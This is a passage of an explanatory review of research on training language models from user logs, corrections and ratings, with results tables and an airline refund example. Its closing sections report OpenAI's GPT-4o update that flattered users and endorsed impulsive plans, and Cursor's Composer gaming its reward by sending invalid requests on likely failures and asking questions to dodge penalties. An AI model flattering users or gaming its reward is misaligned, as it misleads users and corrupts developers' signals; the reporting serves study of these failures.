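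After the Llama model was trained on the rewrites, its replies beat ChatGPT's original ones in 52.0% of an AI judge's comparisons, up from 32.5%. The researchers also trained a comparison model on replies that Llama wrote without seeing the complaint or the original reply. That model reached 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points gained didn't depend on the complaint. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares replies to general instructions, the Llama model scored 20.9% before training and 35.2% after training on the rewrites, while the comparison model scored 34.7%.

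The reward model made a much larger difference on AlpacaEval. Llama generated 64 replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst using a summary of that user's apparent preferences. Training on these pairs raised the score to 77.9%, but using a reward model without the summaries raised it nearly as much, to 77.0%. The summaries helped more with matching individual users' tastes, where the win rate was 61.0% with them and 52.7% without.

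Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning, but from simulated users rather than real ones. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated a user who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four harder tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of the tests covered science and other subjects, so memorised answers to the mathematics problems probably don't explain the gain. The researchers don't report results on these tests for a model trained on solutions rewritten without the comments, so the comments may have contributed little.

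Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They used the logged GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies unchanged and compared their method with plain copying.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | After copying | After learning from follow-ups | Qwen3-8B | After learning from follow-ups | Same, on random chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
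| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 18.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 73.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard) | 9.0 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training the model to copy the logged replies made it worse on all four tests. Many of those replies came from a weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Learning from the users' follow-ups avoided this damage, but most of the gains were small. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, the larger model's improvement amounts to about six prompts. Both models followed instructions better and got higher scores from a judge, but their results on mathematics and coding were mixed.

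The method most clearly succeeded at teaching a disposition, a general tendency in how a model replies. An AI model simulated a user who liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. A taste for short answers applies to almost any question, so the model could learn it from very few examples.

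### Telling a correction from noise

Wang and colleagues point out that a model can't easily tell whether surprising feedback is valuable or wrong. If the airline's €60 fee wasn't in the model's training data, a correct complaint about the fee may be as unexpected as one a customer made up.

Their system first groups similar requests and complaints. For each group, the original model predicts the rules a good reply should follow, and another model measures how far these are from the rules extracted from users' feedback. If the two sets of rules are close, the system trains an "expert" adapter to answer directly, and keeps it only if its replies beat the original model's on held-out examples. For the other groups, it trains a "critic" adapter that reads a draft and predicts what users would complain about, and the original model then revises the draft. Each new request goes to the nearest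 group, or to the original model if no group is close.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested this on MemoryBench, where a simulated user responds to each model's replies. The table gives normalised scores for Qwen3-8B on short requests.

| Method | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| Rules from the log, looked up and added to the prompt | 71.5 | 67.7 |
| Full method without grouping | 71.0 | 74.7 |
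| Critic adapters only | 75.4 | 72.8 |
| Expert adapters only | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Both kinds of adapter | 77.1 | 76.3 |

Adding the rules to the prompt made the model worse, because rules drawn from one request often didn't suit the next. The critics helped less than the experts, and the researchers suggest that a critic learns to predict the usual feedback instead of what the particular user would say. The full system also did better than the alternatives on real users' messages from a subset of WildChat, as scored by a reward model.

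Filtering mattered even more for Jin and colleagues. On their user-based tests, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points when a reward model had removed poor examples and only 2.5 when it hadn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method worked better on unfiltered chats, though it still gained less from them and slightly lowered the score on mathematics and coding.

### Copying what users kept

Copying works much better when the model copies the user's own correction. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that programmers ended up with after seeing its suggestions. Their log records edits rather than conversations, but the airline's staff produce equivalent data whenever they change a draft from "€180" to "€371" before sending it.

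The researchers' software records the text before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, it saves whatever code is now between those two pieces of text. Another model trims this code to the part that was needed when the suggestion was made, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal details. The researchers then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 of these examples.

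Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, and the share of their code that the model wrote rose from 36.1% to 40.6%.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the model programs better. The researchers trimmed the training examples so that a programmer could check each one within seconds, and included one empty example for every ten others to teach the model when to suggest nothing. Both changes could raise acceptance by altering the length and timing of suggestions. But fewer suggestions can't fully explain the increase, because the model also wrote a larger share of the code.

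### Whether memorised answers could explain the gains

Of these four studies, only the one by Wang and colleagues reports using low-rank adapters. None includes a direct test for memorised answers in its main experiments.

Wang and colleagues tested their system on new requests, but these came from the same collections of tasks as the log. The way they grouped chats could also make memorisation more useful. If the airline's chats about the €240 ticket formed one group, its expert adapter could learn to answer "€180" every time. The adapter would pass the check on held-out chats from that group, and the system would send it more questions about that ticket. To detect this, the airline could change the fare in some of those questions while keeping the wording similar enough that the system still sends them to the same adapter.

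In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, the user's follow-up can supply the answer that the model learns. If the passenger writes "No, it's €371", the model can give "371" a high probability by copying it from her message. Training then makes "371" more likely even without that message, and the model never has to do the subtraction. The researchers could compare training on follow-ups that state the right answer with training on ones that only point out an error. If only the first kind helped, and only on the same questions, the model would have learned answers.

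Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for most of the gains in Jin and colleagues' study, because the judges compared replies to open-ended requests. Such requests can have many good replies, so recalling one from the log would rarely help. But the study's tests don't separate a better method of answering from a more pleasing manner, or show whether the original model could have done as well with better instructions.

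The gain among outside users in Dong and colleagues' study makes it unlikely that the model relied mainly on Tencent's internal code. The model could still have memorised passages that programmers everywhere repeat. Comparing how often users accept suggestions that match the training set with how often they accept the rest would help to measure this.

### When the log leaves out the reasoning

Training on replies without their reasoning can change how a reasoning model behaves. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used adapters to fine-tune four small reasoning models on chemistry questions, with training answers that included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. They then measured how often the models still wrote a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the final answer.

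The share of chemistry replies with a valid trace fell to 0% for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while their accuracy on unseen chemistry questions rose to between 50% and 57%. A company that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that valid traces had disappeared.

The loss sometimes spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote a valid trace for 60% of problems and answered 80% correctly overall. It got 98% right when it wrote a valid trace, which implies about 53% when it didn't. The missing traces may not account for the whole gap, since the model may have skipped them more often on problems it was more likely to get wrong anyway.

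The results depended heavily on how the training data represented the missing trace. One format put an empty reasoning block before each answer, and the other left the block out. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces in 71% of chemistry replies and 100% of GSM8K replies with the empty block, compared with 0% and 58% without it. Qwen3-8B did better without the block, although its standard format includes one.

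Masking is the simplest remedy. It keeps the empty block in the training text but excludes its tokens from the loss, so training no longer rewards the model for leaving the block empty. With masking, 62% of Llama-R1-8B's chemistry replies still had valid traces, and 54% did when the prompt was also excluded from the loss. Another remedy, which takes more work, is to have a stronger model write the missing traces. After training on traces from GPT-5-mini, Llama-R1-8B wrote valid ones nearly 100% of the time on all the tests. But Olmo-3-7B, which tended to break its traces off midway, did so more often after this training, and its rate of valid traces on GSM8K fell to 22%, compared with 69% with masking.

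A model may still reason after it stops writing traces. The chemistry answers began with an explanation, so the models could still work through a question in the visible reply. Staff replies with only a greeting and "€371" would leave less room for that. The study used no user logs and didn't test for memorisation.

*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) reports that adding reasoning traces doesn't always help. They trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 synthetic financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. A larger model supplied the labels and the traces. The table compares training with and without traces under otherwise identical settings.

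| Measure | Original model | Labels only | Labels and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the right label | 77.3% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Gives the right label the highest probability | 52.6% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Training on labels alone also gave the model more accurate probabilities. Cutting the traces to about a quarter of their length narrowed this gap but didn't close it, and splitting the adapter into one part for traces and another for labels made no real difference.

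The tests may have put training on traces at a disadvantage. The researchers turned the model's thinking mode off for every test and measured the label probabilities straight after the prompt. An adapter that had learned to give the label after a trace had less practice at giving it immediately. When the researchers kept the traces in the training text but calculated the loss only on the labels, the model gave the right label the highest probability just 56.7% of the time. On one measure, how often the model wrote the right label, an adapter trained with the loss weighted heavily towards the trace scored 82.0%, slightly above the 80.7% for training on labels alone.

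Yang and colleagues found the opposite with spatial puzzles, where their adapters learned little without worked solutions. The difference is probably that a headline about a merger requires one judgement, while the puzzles require several steps in order. The airline may therefore need only labels to teach its assistant to recognise luggage complaints, but worked steps to teach it an unfamiliar refund calculation.

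### What companies report from live use

Companies have published a few accounts of training on their own users' behaviour. These accounts describe large systems that outsiders can't inspect, and none includes a test for memorised answers.

Giga's *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026) reports that the company's customer-service assistants wrote their reasoning into replies in about 1% of conversations. The assistants ran on the model GLM-5.2, with reasoning turned off to save time. One told a customer, for instance, that the transfer policy required it to try to resolve the issue first. New instructions fixed each case that Giga found, but the problem then appeared elsewhere.

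Giga trained a rank-64 adapter with DPO on about 3,500 pairs of replies. In each pair, only the worse reply contained a leak. The model itself wrote all the text, in synthetic conversations that followed the course of real ones but used invented customers and details. Because DPO can make both replies less likely, Giga added a term that rewarded the model for keeping the clean reply probable. With this term, training made the leaking replies far less likely and left the probability of the clean ones almost unchanged.

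When Giga replayed 44,986 assistant turns from real conversations, the original model leaked 111 times and the trained model never did. If leaks on different turns are independent, this suggests that the trained model's true leak rate is below about one in 15,000. Giga also tested the trained model on ten invented businesses, in industries and languages absent from the training data, and it leaked less often than the original.

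The training had small side effects. A judge rated 5.9% of the trained model's replies as substantively worse than the ones customers had received, compared with 4.6% for the original model. The difference is nearly 600 replies, while the training removed 111 leaks. But the comparison favours the original model, because it had written the replies customers received and the judge marked almost any different action as worse. On a separate set of ordinary turns, the trained model chose the right action as often as before. The adapter taught the model a disposition to keep its reasoning out of replies, but no new way to handle a customer's problem.

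User ratings can teach a model an unwanted disposition. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

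OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for flattery. A company that trains a model on ratings and then judges it by ratings can easily miss this kind of failure. The airline would have the same problem if its assistant learned to promise generous refunds.

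Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and checks the new version before releasing it. The short cycle keeps nearly all the training data close to what the current model would write. In earlier work on a code-completion model, Cursor explained that its estimate of how to improve the model is valid only when the suggestions come from the version being trained.

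In live comparisons, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and follow-ups from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%. These gains could come from better programming or from better judgement about what to change and when to ask.

The model also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model sent an invalid request to other software, so the model learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward. Both tendencies carried over to new tasks, so success on unseen cases alone would not have shown that the model had learned what Cursor wanted. A refund assistant that loses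 reward for wrong amounts could similarly learn to keep asking for the booking number.
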